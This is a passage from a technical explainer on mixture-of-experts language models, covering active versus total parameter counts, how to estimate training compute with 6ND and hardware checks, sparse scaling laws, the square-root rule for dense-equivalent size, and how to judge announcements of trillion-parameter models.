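| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sep 2026 | 552, plus 196 in lookup tables | 16 writing, 8 reading | 35 when writing |
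| Muse Spark Open | Oct 2026 | 816 | 42 | 19 |

Sparsity factors vary so much that a reader can infer little about a model's active parameter count from its total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly three times as many parameters as Nemotron 3 Ultra but uses fewer per token.

### How the forms spread

Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. By early 2024, Qwen was using an A to mark the active parameter count, and later Qwen names put the total before it. Of the 75 sparse models in Raschka's table, 23 have labels in this form, including models from NVIDIA, Google, Tencent and JetBrains. None of the 75 has a label like 8x7B, and Mistral AI's recent models have no size in their names.

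Meta has also changed how it names models. Its Llama 4 names started with the active count, but the full name of its October 2026 release is Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B, according to Mixpeek, a software company that catalogues models. The dates suggest that other developers copied Qwen, though Google DeepMind explains the A without saying where it came from.

### What developers gain from each number

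Developers have documented only a few reasons for their choice of figures in model names. OpenAI cites simplicity. Google links the small numbers in its names to memory and speed, and Google DeepMind states in its model card that 26B A4B runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model.

In announcing A2.7B, Qwen emphasised that the model matched 7-billion-parameter models with "only 2.7 billion activated parameters". It also called the model about one-third the size of Qwen1.5-7B, based on active parameters outside the embeddings (2.0 billion against 6.5 billion). By total parameters, A2.7B is nearly twice as large as Qwen1.5-7B, at 14.3 billion against 7.7 billion.

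Other motives have to be inferred. A small parameter figure makes a model with a good benchmark score look efficient, while a large one groups it with the biggest models. Meta may have wanted that grouping when it introduced "the most capable US open-weight model" with its 816 billion total first. But Meta also promotes running the model on a desktop computer, and a buyer needs the total to know whether it will fit. Either reason could explain the change.

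### What a complete statement of size contains

Some documents already report total and active parameters separately. NVIDIA's page for gpt-oss-20b (2025) lists both but rounds them to 20 and 4 billion, which lowers the apparent sparsity factor from 5.8 to 5. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* gives both counts, along with the number of layers, the number of experts and how many experts the router chooses. Hugging Face's automatic count is a single number. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document "the architecture and number of parameters", but does not separately require the active count.

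A listed parameter total can leave out whole components. Google DeepMind lists Gemma 4 31B at 30.7 billion parameters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 29.29 billion for the main matrices and 1.41 billion for the embeddings, which add up to 30.7 billion. The listed total therefore excludes the component that processes images (about 0.55 billion parameters) and a helper that drafts tokens ahead (0.5 billion).

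Models with exactly the same total and active parameter counts can still have different designs. Liew and colleagues trained small models that matched on both counts but differed in the number and size of their experts, and the models' error at predicting text differed by up to about 1%. A full statement of size therefore needs the model's dimensions as well. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b gives nearly all the figures in the table below, and the expert width can be calculated from the other figures.

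| Field | Entry for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Release and date | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |
| Total parameters, to at least three digits | 116.83 billion |
| Breakdown of the total | 114.71 billion in feed-forward blocks, 0.96 billion in attention, 1.16 billion in the input table and output head |
| Parts outside the total, such as lookup tables, prediction modules and image encoders | None listed |
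| Active parameters, with the rule for embeddings | 5.13 billion, including the output head but not the input table |
| Range and average, if the active count varies by token or between reading and writing | Fixed |
| Layers and width | 36 layers, width 2,880 |
| Experts per layer, number chosen, shared experts | 128, of which the router chooses 4; none shared |
| Expert width | 2,880 |
| Bits per parameter, for each part | 4.25 for the experts, 16 for the rest |
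| File size | 60.8 GiB |

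## Calculating training compute for a sparse model

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. The formula leaves out some computation, which would add about a fifth to V3's estimate. Using total parameters for N causes a much larger error, multiplying V3's estimate by 18.

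### Where the 6 comes from

Suppose one of the network's matrices has n parameters. For each training token, the computer does three calculations with it, which *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, counts as follows:

- Forward: multiply the token's numbers by the matrix. This takes 2n FLOP, as it does when the finished model runs.
- Backward, for the inputs: work out how the model's error would change if each number entering the matrix changed. The layer below needs this result for its own backward step. This takes another 2n FLOP.
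- Backward, for the parameters: work out how the error would change if each parameter changed, which shows how to adjust it. This takes 2n FLOP too.

Training takes 6n operations per token for a matrix with n parameters. Adding this up over all the matrices a token uses gives 6N, where N is the number of active parameters, and multiplying by the number of training tokens, D, gives 6ND. Updating the parameters added almost no compute for DeepSeek-V3, which did so only once per 63 million tokens for most of its training.

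If a token skips an expert, that expert takes no part in any of the three calculations for that token, so N has to be the active count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) for dense models, where the total and active counts are equal. But OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), already had a column for the fraction of parameters active per token. The value for T5 is one half, because each token passes through only one of the model's two halves.

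Papers also differ on whether N includes the vocabulary tables. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study included them. For compute, N should include the output head but not the input table. N is then 36.6 billion for V3, so the rounded figure of 37 billion is 1% too high.

The factor of 6 assumes that training adjusts every parameter. Developers sometimes freeze a model and train only a small add-on. Training then skips the third calculation for the frozen parameters, so *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) counts 4 FLOP for each of them.

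### DeepSeek-V3, right and wrong

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 671 billion total parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

- Right: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP
- Wrong: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0e25 FLOP

Using total instead of active parameters overstates training compute by the sparsity factor, so the error grows as models become sparser. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its 49 billion active parameters give 9.7e24 FLOP, while its total of 1.6 trillion would give 3.2e26, or 33 times as much. The correct figure is only 3% below 1e25 FLOP, a legal threshold in the EU, so even a small adjustment could move it over the threshold.

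### Checking the result against GPU-hours

A second method starts from the chips:

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower links to meet export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed the chips reached and its share of the peak, which imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips had run at that peak throughout, they would have done 9.9e24 FLOP. The 6ND figure is 33% of that.

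Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, so 33% is plausible. The wrong figure of 6.0e25 would need 600% of peak speed. This check would catch the error even if the person doing the calculation didn't know the model was sparse.

Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.9% for V3. The 33% estimate is lower partly because it uses all 2.788 million hours, which include later stages, when pretraining alone took 2.664 million. It also uses 6N, which gives 222 billion FLOP per token, while DeepSeek counts 250 billion by including attention between tokens. Using the pretraining hours and DeepSeek's FLOP count gives 39%.

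Their throughput figures also agree. The cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per chip per second. At 250 billion FLOP per token, each chip performed 385 trillion FLOP/s, which is the speed they report.

### Why the two methods can disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how people define utilisation. Zhao and colleagues also give a figure of 43.7%, which counts the whole attention calculation, including the unused comparisons with later tokens.

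Recomputation is another cause. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), this adds a full forward pass, so the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A compute estimate based on a utilisation figure that includes the repeated work is then a third higher than 6ND. For V3, DeepSeek recomputed only a few steps that take little compute.

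Using the peak speed for the wrong number format can cause a larger error. DeepSeek trained V3 with most matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chips' speed compared with 16-bit. Assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak gives 7.9e24 FLOP, 2.4 times the 6ND figure. DeepSeek's utilisation figures are based on the 16-bit peak, so the formula has to use that peak too.

Utilisation may also be lower for sparse models, because tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) concludes that communication limits the speed of sparse training unless developers design for it. DeepSeek found that V3 needed about as much time for communication as for computation, and built its own scheduling system to do both at once. With less careful engineering, utilisation could fall below 30%.

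When a developer publishes the active parameters (N) and the training tokens (D), 6ND is more reliable than the hardware method. Published values of N and D are usually rounded by only a few percent, while a guess of 50% utilisation instead of 30% raises the hardware estimate by two-thirds. The hardware method is more useful when only the chips and the length of the run are known. If all the inputs are available, it's best to solve for utilisation. A result above 60% or below 20% of the 16-bit peak is a good reason to recheck the parameter count, token count and GPU-hours.

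### Corrections and their size

| Correction | What to do | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over long contexts | Add it | 14% for V3 at 4,096 tokens; more than the rest of the model at 32,000 |
| Router | Nothing, if the active count includes it | 0.3% of V3's active parameters |
| Padding and dropped tokens | Add or subtract if the developer describes them | None reported for V3; can exceed 10% elsewhere |
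| Extra prediction modules | Add their active parameters to N | 4% for V3 |
| Number format | Leave the FLOP count alone; match the peak speed to the utilisation figure | Up to 2× in the hardware method |
| Repeated data | Count a token each time the model reads it | Three passes triple D |
| Continued pretraining | Add 6ND for each stage, plus attention | 3% for V3's long-context stages |
| Reinforcement learning | Count at least 8 FLOP per parameter per token | Post-training took 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours; potentially much more in newer models |
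| Weights from an earlier model | Add the earlier model's training compute | Can exceed the new training |

**Attention.** For a standard dense model, the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues put the extra work at about context length / (12 × width) of the rest. This gives 5% for V3, which has a width of 7,168. The true figure is 14%, because V3's 128 attention heads are together nearly three times as wide as the model. In each head, comparing a token with one earlier token takes 192 multiplications and using the result takes 128. A token in a text of 4,096 has about 2,048 tokens before it on average, so the work per token is

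3 × 2 × 61 layers × 128 heads × (192 + 128) × 2,048 = 30.7 billion FLOP

where the 2 is for multiplying and adding and the 3 covers the forward and backward passes. Adding 6 × 36.6 billion gives 250.3 billion, which agrees with DeepSeek's 250 billion.

After the main run, DeepSeek trained V3 on texts of up to 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes and number of steps imply that these two stages used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. They took about 1.0e23 FLOP, nearly four times the 6ND estimate, because attention accounts for most of the compute at these lengths. DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention should make this correction much smaller for V4 models.

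**Padding and dropped tokens.** Some training systems give each expert a fixed number of slots in every batch. If the system assigns more tokens to an expert than it has slots, the excess tokens are dropped, meaning they skip that expert. If some slots stay empty, the chip fills them with zeros and multiplies those. V3 dropped no tokens. In a model of the same shape with 25% more slots than needed, padding would add about 14% to the chips' work, since the chosen experts hold 20.4 of the 36.6 billion active parameters. Dropping 5% of the assignments would reduce the work by about 3%.

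**Prediction modules.** V3's extra prediction module adds to the work of training. The layer sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) make it possible to estimate the module's active parameters:

- Attention: 0.19 billion
- Nine experts: 0.40 billion
- A matrix that combines two inputs: 0.10 billion
- A second use of the output head: 0.93 billion

The sum is 1.6 billion parameters, or 4% of the main model's active count. The module shares its output head with the main model but still repeats the multiplication. DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token appears to exclude the module, because the main model and attention already account for all of it.

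Adding attention, the module and the long-context stages brings V3's training compute to about 4.0e24 FLOP.

**Repeated data.** Developers sometimes report the size of a dataset rather than the number of tokens processed. If a model reads 5 trillion tokens three times, D is 15 trillion. For V3, 14.8 trillion is the number of tokens processed, because the phases in its training schedule (10 trillion, 4.3 trillion and 0.5 trillion tokens) add up to that total.

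During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and then learns from their scores. Writing takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and learning takes 6, so the total is 8. If the developer discards an answer, it takes only the 2 for writing. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also counts a reward model, which scores each answer, and a critic, which estimates the score at every token. If both are as large as the main model, the reward model adds 2 and training the critic adds at least 6, for a total of 16 or more.

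V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, but this is a poor guide to later models. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. An estimate based on V4's 33 trillion pretraining tokens omits the compute used in both steps.

When a sparse model starts from an earlier model's weights, each training stage needs its own N and D. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, copies its weights into a sparse model with 12 billion active parameters, and trains that on another trillion tokens. The two stages use 8.4e22 and 7.2e22 FLOP, or 1.6e23 in total. Using 12 billion parameters for all 3 trillion tokens would overestimate the total at 2.2e23 FLOP, and counting only the second stage would leave out more than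 half of it.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI's database is a common source of compute figures. If a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count operations, using only the active experts for sparse models, and uses the hardware method when it lacks the details to do so. It does not adjust for number format.

Epoch AI's main compute figure includes the compute used to pretrain any base model, while fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-R1 and V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Anyone comparing Epoch's figure with a developer's therefore needs to check which training stages each one includes.

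Epoch gives each entry one of three confidence labels. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | Reported figures, or a hardware estimate where only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Several ambiguous details |
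| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time, as for GPT-4 |

These ranges are wide. For an estimate of 3.3e24 labeled "Confident", the true value could be anywhere from 1.1e24 to 9.9e24, although the published details of V3 allow much more precision. Each label also covers compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects the least certain of the three, so a well-documented compute figure can have a poor label.

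When developers disclose too little for either method, Epoch AI has estimated compute from benchmark scores:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Read off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve.
4. Take the median across benchmarks.

Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, by withholding those figures and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model with 236 billion total and 21 billion active parameters. The method estimated 4.6e24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0e24. If sparse models get better scores for the same compute, a curve fitted mostly to dense models will overestimate their compute,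 but one model is little evidence that they do.

The method also becomes less accurate over time. Newer models need less training compute to reach the same score, so curves based on older models overestimate their compute. Epoch declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also declined to use it for reasoning models such as o1, because part of their score comes from extra computation when answering.

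Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute. The estimates already assume such a relationship, so the result would be circular.

### Why one run's cost isn't the development cost

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Such an estimate depends as much on the assumed price as on the hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, about 10% fewer, but a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure.

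DeepSeek states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Zhao and colleagues describe how the company tests each technique on small models, makes a few adjustments at large scale and then does one full run. The technical report gives enough detail to estimate some of this work. Two of its tables compare eight trial runs:

- Four runs with 2.4 billion active parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens each: 0.8e23 FLOP
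- Four runs with 20.9 billion active parameters and 540 or 578 billion tokens each: 2.8e23 FLOP

Together they used about 11% as much compute as V3's main run. DeepSeek also tested 8-bit training on models of about these two sizes for roughly a trillion tokens each. If the 16-bit comparison runs were equally long, the published trials used about a fifth as much compute as the main run in total. Unpublished trials, work on the training data and the development of earlier models would add to this.

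Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the three companies it studied. Converting a company's whole research budget into FLOP will therefore greatly overestimate the compute of its final run. Experiments also tend to have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs or while researchers fix failed jobs. An estimate of the company's total research compute will therefore be too high if it assumes the utilisation of a final run.

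## Comparing a sparse model with a dense one

Kimi K2, a sparse model from 2025, stores 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Meta's Llama 3 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. K2 needs more storage because it has 2.6 times as many total parameters, but Llama does more arithmetic per token because it has nearly 13 times as many active parameters.

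A common rule of thumb equates K2's ability to that of a dense model with about 180 billion parameters, assuming the same training data and methods. Estimates from experiments on much smaller models range from about 110 to 280 billion. All these figures are below Llama's 405 billion, but K2 is a year newer, and better data and training can matter more than size.

### What to hold equal

Researchers usually compare models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Whether a sparse or a dense model reaches the lower loss depends on what the two have in common.

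| Held equal | Usually better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and training tokens | Sparse | Same arithmetic, more parameters stored |
| Total parameters and training tokens | Dense | Uses every parameter on each token, but costs several times as much to train |
| Total parameters and training compute | Moderately sparse | Can train on more tokens |
| Training compute only | Sparse | Can store many more parameters |
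| Memory | Sparse for small training budgets, dense for large ones | A large budget can train a dense model that fills the memory |
| Cost of reading prompts | Sparse | Cost follows active parameters |
| Cost of writing quickly | Unclear, possibly dense | Cost depends heavily on total parameters |

A sparse model can easily have the same number of active parameters as a dense one. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives the rule that the router should choose four experts if each is a quarter of the size of the dense model's feed-forward block.

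Two models with the same total parameters can need different amounts of memory, because memory also depends on precision. K2 at 4 bits per parameter takes less memory than Llama at 16.

Sparse and dense models are harder to match on serving cost. Epoch AI estimates that, for fast text generation in short conversations, a sparse model with a factor of 8 costs about as much to serve as a dense model half its total size. With a factor of 4, the equivalent dense model is 65% of the sparse model's total size. K2 has a factor of 33, so it should cost less than a dense model of 520 billion parameters. That limit is too close to Llama's 405 billion to tell whether K2 or Llama is cheaper.

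A sparse model can have several dense equivalents even when only computing demands are compared. Using leaked figures for GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that it matched a dense model of 275 billion parameters in arithmetic and one of 1.8 trillion in memory traffic. For generating text quickly, Epoch AI combined memory traffic with the delays from passing data between chips and got an equivalent of about 950 billion.

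### The square-root rule

The rule of thumb for ability is

dense-equivalent size = √(total parameters × active parameters)

- Kimi K2: √(1,040 × 32) = 182 billion
- Mixtral 8x7B: √(46.7 × 12.9) = 24.5 billion

The same rule can be written as active parameters × √(sparsity factor). A model with a sparsity factor of 8 should then perform like a dense model with 2.8 times its active parameters, and a model with a factor of 30 like a dense model with 5.5 times its active parameters.

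The rule also explains the last row of the table. A model with a factor of 8 performs like a dense model with 35% of its total parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that generating text with it costs as much as with a dense model that has 50%. For fast text generation, a dense model of equal cost would perform better, although training it would take about four times as much compute per token.

The rule's origin is unclear. It appears mainly on forums and in online calculators, and none of the scaling-law papers discussed below derives it. In a Hacker News discussion, the user coder543 objected that the rule was years old, often quoted on Reddit and no longer relevant. The formula is the geometric mean of the total and active parameter counts, a natural compromise when neither count alone is right.

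### Scaling laws for sparse models

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from a model's size and training data. Clark and colleagues published an early one for sparse models in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), which also defined an effective parameter count, a more formal version of dense-equivalent size. Their law was

L = aÊ^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê)

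where L is loss, N is the number of active parameters and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at high counts. The other letters are fitted constants. The γ term makes the benefit of extra experts shrink as the model grows, so Clark and colleagues concluded that sparse models were more efficient only up to a certain size.

They had trained every model on the same amount of data, though, and larger models need more. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, added a second term for the number of training tokens, D:

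L = aÊ^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + bÊ^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

They fitted it to more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. The benefit of experts still shrinks as N grows, but it increases with D, and when both grow together the benefit increases overall.

For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to L = mN^μ + nD^ν + 1.3637, with these constants:

| Experts | m | μ | n | ν |
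|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.36 | −0.1817 | 53.98 | −0.1965 |
| 8 | 21.83 | −0.1676 | 119.9 | −0.2338 |
| 32 | 16.54 | −0.1557 | 234.7 | −0.2652 |

Ludziejewski and colleagues also tested whether a sparse model can win at equal total size. They trained a dense model of 1.1 billion parameters and sparse ones with two and four experts, using the same total parameters and training compute. The sparse models reached lower loss, and used 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token. The authors' advice is that a model with up to eight experts will beat a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on as many times more tokens as it has experts. ("Compute-optimal" means that the budget is split between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss.)

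With a fixed amount of memory, the best number of experts falls as the training budget grows. For a chip with 80 gigabytes, Ludziejewski and colleagues recommend at least 32 experts at 1e21 FLOP, 16 at 1e22, 8 at 1e23 and a dense model at 1e24. With eight such chips, 16 experts are still best at 1e24.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied the share of inactive experts, S, from 0 to 98%, with training budgets of 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. A factor of 8 corresponds to an S of about 87.5%, and a factor of 30 to about 97%. Their law is

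L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

where N is now the total parameter count. When they placed no limit on total parameters, sparser models always reached lower loss for the same compute. With a fixed total there was a best level of sparsity, and below about 500 million parameters it was usually zero.

The paper reports in its results that that best level falls as the training budget grows, but states in its summary that it rises. The memory recommendations of Ludziejewski and colleagues support the claim that it falls.

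Li, Lo and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?*, matching total parameters, training compute and the amount of unique data. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, the best models used about 20% of their parameters per token. At the 2-billion size, models using anywhere from about 15% to 48% of their parameters beat the dense model.

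With 20% of its parameters active, the 2-billion-parameter sparse model had to train on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense one to use the same compute. Li and colleagues repeated data to supply the extra tokens, and the sparse models still had lower error on held-out text.

Repetition did more damage on benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter sparse model trained on fresh data beat a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute on 12 of 16 tests. The version trained on repeated data beat it on only 4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, that version scored 24.6%, about chance, while the dense model scored 31.3%. Repetition therefore seems a poor substitute for new text when a model has to learn facts.

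Most recent open models have active shares well below this optimum of 20%, and the charts in *MoE Model Sparsity* show these shares falling over time. The optimum applies when total parameters are fixed, but many developers may be limited more by compute than by memory, so a lower share may be a reasonable choice for them.

In 2026, Liew and colleagues separated the effect of the number of experts from that of the number chosen. For models trained on the same number of tokens, they found

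L ∝ (total parameters)^−0.052 × s^0.018 × (experts)^0.005

where s is the number of experts divided by the number chosen. At a fixed total, making a model sparser raises its loss, and so does splitting it into more experts at the same s. One reason is that more experts leave less room for the layers and width that every token uses.

### Testing the rule against the laws

Each scaling law can be solved for the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss as the sparse model when trained on the same tokens. The table gives that size as a multiple of the sparse model's active parameters.

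| Law | Sparsity factor | Multiple from the law | Multiple from the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 8 experts, 1e22 FLOP | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts, 1e22 FLOP | 22 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Liew and colleagues, 8 of 64 experts | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Liew and colleagues, 8 of 256 experts | 20 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Abnar and colleagues, 1e20 FLOP | 8 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
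| Abnar and colleagues, 1e20 FLOP | 30 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

The rule's figures are 20–35% higher than those from two of the laws and about 35% lower than those from the third. The rows for Liew and colleagues are the least certain, because they extrapolate a law fitted to sparse models to dense ones.

A comparison of finished models also fits the rule. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters and matched a 7-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same amount of data. The rule gives DeepSeekMoE a dense equivalent of 6.3 billion parameters.

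The rule gives a reasonable rough estimate, which should be reported with a range of about a third either way. It estimates the dense-equivalent size for general skill at predicting text, and the size for a particular ability can differ. For example, the number of facts a model stores tracks its total parameters more closely. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss, the denser ones did better at reading comprehension.

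### How much compute sparsity saves

A compute multiplier is the training compute a dense model would need to match a sparse one, divided by the training compute the sparse model used. Forum estimates of future model sizes often use a multiplier of about 3 for a sparsity factor of 8 and about 6 for a factor of 30. These figures were read off plots in the paper by Abnar and colleagues.

The constants from Ludziejewski and colleagues allow an independent check. With a budget of 1e22 FLOP, the best split between size and data for each model is:

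| Experts | Sparsity factor | Active parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1 | 18.8 billion | 89 billion | 2.157 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 14.4 billion | 116 billion | 2.107 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 22 | 12.2 billion | 137 billion | 2.070 | 3.5 |

The last column gives the compute budget at which a dense model, with the budget split in the best way, reaches the same predicted loss as the sparse model. For 8 experts this is 2e22 FLOP. Small errors in loss matter here, since the largest error on the runs that Ludziejewski and colleagues held out was 0.018, which corresponds to about 27% in compute.

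Interpolating to a factor of 8 gives a multiplier of about 2.3. Extending the trend to a factor of 30, slightly beyond the range they tested, gives just under 4. At 1e20 FLOP, the fitted formula of Abnar and colleagues gives higher multipliers of about 4 and 8. The forum figures of 3 and 6 lie between these two sets of estimates and are fair central estimates, with plausible ranges of roughly 2–4 and 4–8.

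The savings may also depend on the design of the experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues used large experts and chose one per token, and they expect smaller experts to increase the savings. In an earlier projection for models with many small experts, the multiplier was as high as 20 at 1e20 FLOP.

### How much more data a sparse model wants

The forum estimates also assume that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises by the same factor as the compute multiplier. In that case, a sparse model can match a dense one with the same number of tokens but fewer active parameters. It needs more data only if the developer uses the saved compute to train a better model, and then both the active parameters and the tokens grow by the square root of the multiplier.

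Here is the calculation for a dense model of Llama's size trained on 15 trillion tokens, with multipliers of 3 and 6:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6e25 FLOP |
| Factor 8, same loss | 135 billion | 1.1 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.2e25 FLOP |
| Factor 30, same loss | 68 billion | 2.0 trillion | 15 trillion | 6.1e24 FLOP |
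| Factor 8, same compute | 234 billion | 1.9 trillion | 26 trillion | 3.6e25 FLOP |
| Factor 30, same compute | 165 billion | 5.0 trillion | 37 trillion | 3.6e25 FLOP |

K2 has about the same factor as the model in the third row but less than half as many active parameters. By this calculation, K2 would need more than twice as many total and active parameters to match a dense 405-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

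The scaling law from Ludziejewski and colleagues partly supports the assumption about data. At 1e20 FLOP, a model with 8 experts does best with 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one with 32 experts does best with 6.5 times as many. At 1e22 FLOP, those multiples fall to 1.7 and 2.4. If that trend continues, the best amount of extra data for large sparse models is smaller than the table suggests.

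A developer that has run out of new text can't use the last two rows as they stand. It has to either repeat data or train a model with more active parameters than would otherwise be best, and both reduce the benefit of sparsity.

### How far the small experiments reach

The largest training run that Ludziejewski and colleagues list used about 5e20 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's main run used more than 6,000 times as much. Even the figures above for 1e22 FLOP are an extrapolation by a factor of 20.

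The two laws diverge widely when extended further. At 1e25 FLOP and about eight-fold sparsity, the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 2.5 to 3, while that of Abnar and colleagues gives more than 200. The second figure isn't credible. It comes from the term c/(1 − S)^λ, which depends on sparsity but not on size or data. With the fitted constants, no dense model, however large, could get its loss below 1.40, while a model with eight-fold sparsity could approach 1.27. When Abnar and colleagues tested their formula on models with 98% sparsity that they had left out of the fit, it explained only 68% of the variation in loss.

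Li and colleagues argue that many of the models in that study had too little training, and that this may be why the best sparsity appeared to depend on model size. In their own runs, which used several times more compute, the best active share stayed near 20% at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. That is still a narrow range of sizes for predicting the best share in models with a trillion parameters.

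For large models, using the ranges of 2–4 and 4–8 is therefore safer than extending either formula. These ranges cover only arithmetic, so they can overstate the saving in money, because sparse training often achieves lower utilisation. For example, a model that saves two-thirds of the FLOP but runs at three-quarters of the dense model's utilisation saves only 56% of the GPU-hours.

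## Judging an announcement of a trillion-parameter model

Developers who announce a model with a trillion or more parameters usually lead with the total, which shows how much storage the model needs but not how much computation training it took. In 2021 and 2022, research groups announced systems with totals from 1.2 to 174 trillion parameters. Those with enough published detail for an estimate used about the same amount of training compute as, or less than, GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters. The trillion-parameter models of 2026 are more substantial, but the largest has no published token count.

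### Five questions to ask

1. **How many parameters does it use per token?** Without the active count, nobody outside can estimate the model's arithmetic.
2. **How many tokens did it train on?** This figure and the active count together give the training compute.
3. **Did the developer finish training it?** A few steps are enough to show that a model fits on the machines and to time it. They don't produce a useful model.
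4. **What did the developer test it on?** Low error on the developer's own text shows that the model is learning. Only a comparison with strong smaller models on public tests shows that the extra parameters helped.
5. **Can anyone outside use it?** If the parameters are available for download, others can check both the size and the scores. With a paid service they can check only the scores.

### The sparse models of 2021 and 2022

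| System | Total | Active | Training | Tests | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C (Google, Jan 2021) | 1.57 trillion | About 1.5 billion | At least 500,000 steps | Language tasks | Download |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (BAAI, Jun 2021) | 1.75 trillion | Not published | Token count not published | Benchmarks chosen by the developer | No download of the full model |
| M6-10T (Alibaba, Oct 2021) | 10 trillion | About 79 billion, by inference | About 10 days | Error on its own text | None at announcement |
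| Persia (Kuaishou and partners, Nov 2021) | Up to 100 trillion | A tiny share | Capacity test | Speed at the largest size | Software only |
| GLaM (Google, Dec 2021) | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 600 billion tokens | 29 language tasks | None |
| BaGuaLu (Chinese universities and partners, 2022) | 14.5 trillion timed, 174 trillion possible | Not comparable | Speed test | Speed | None |

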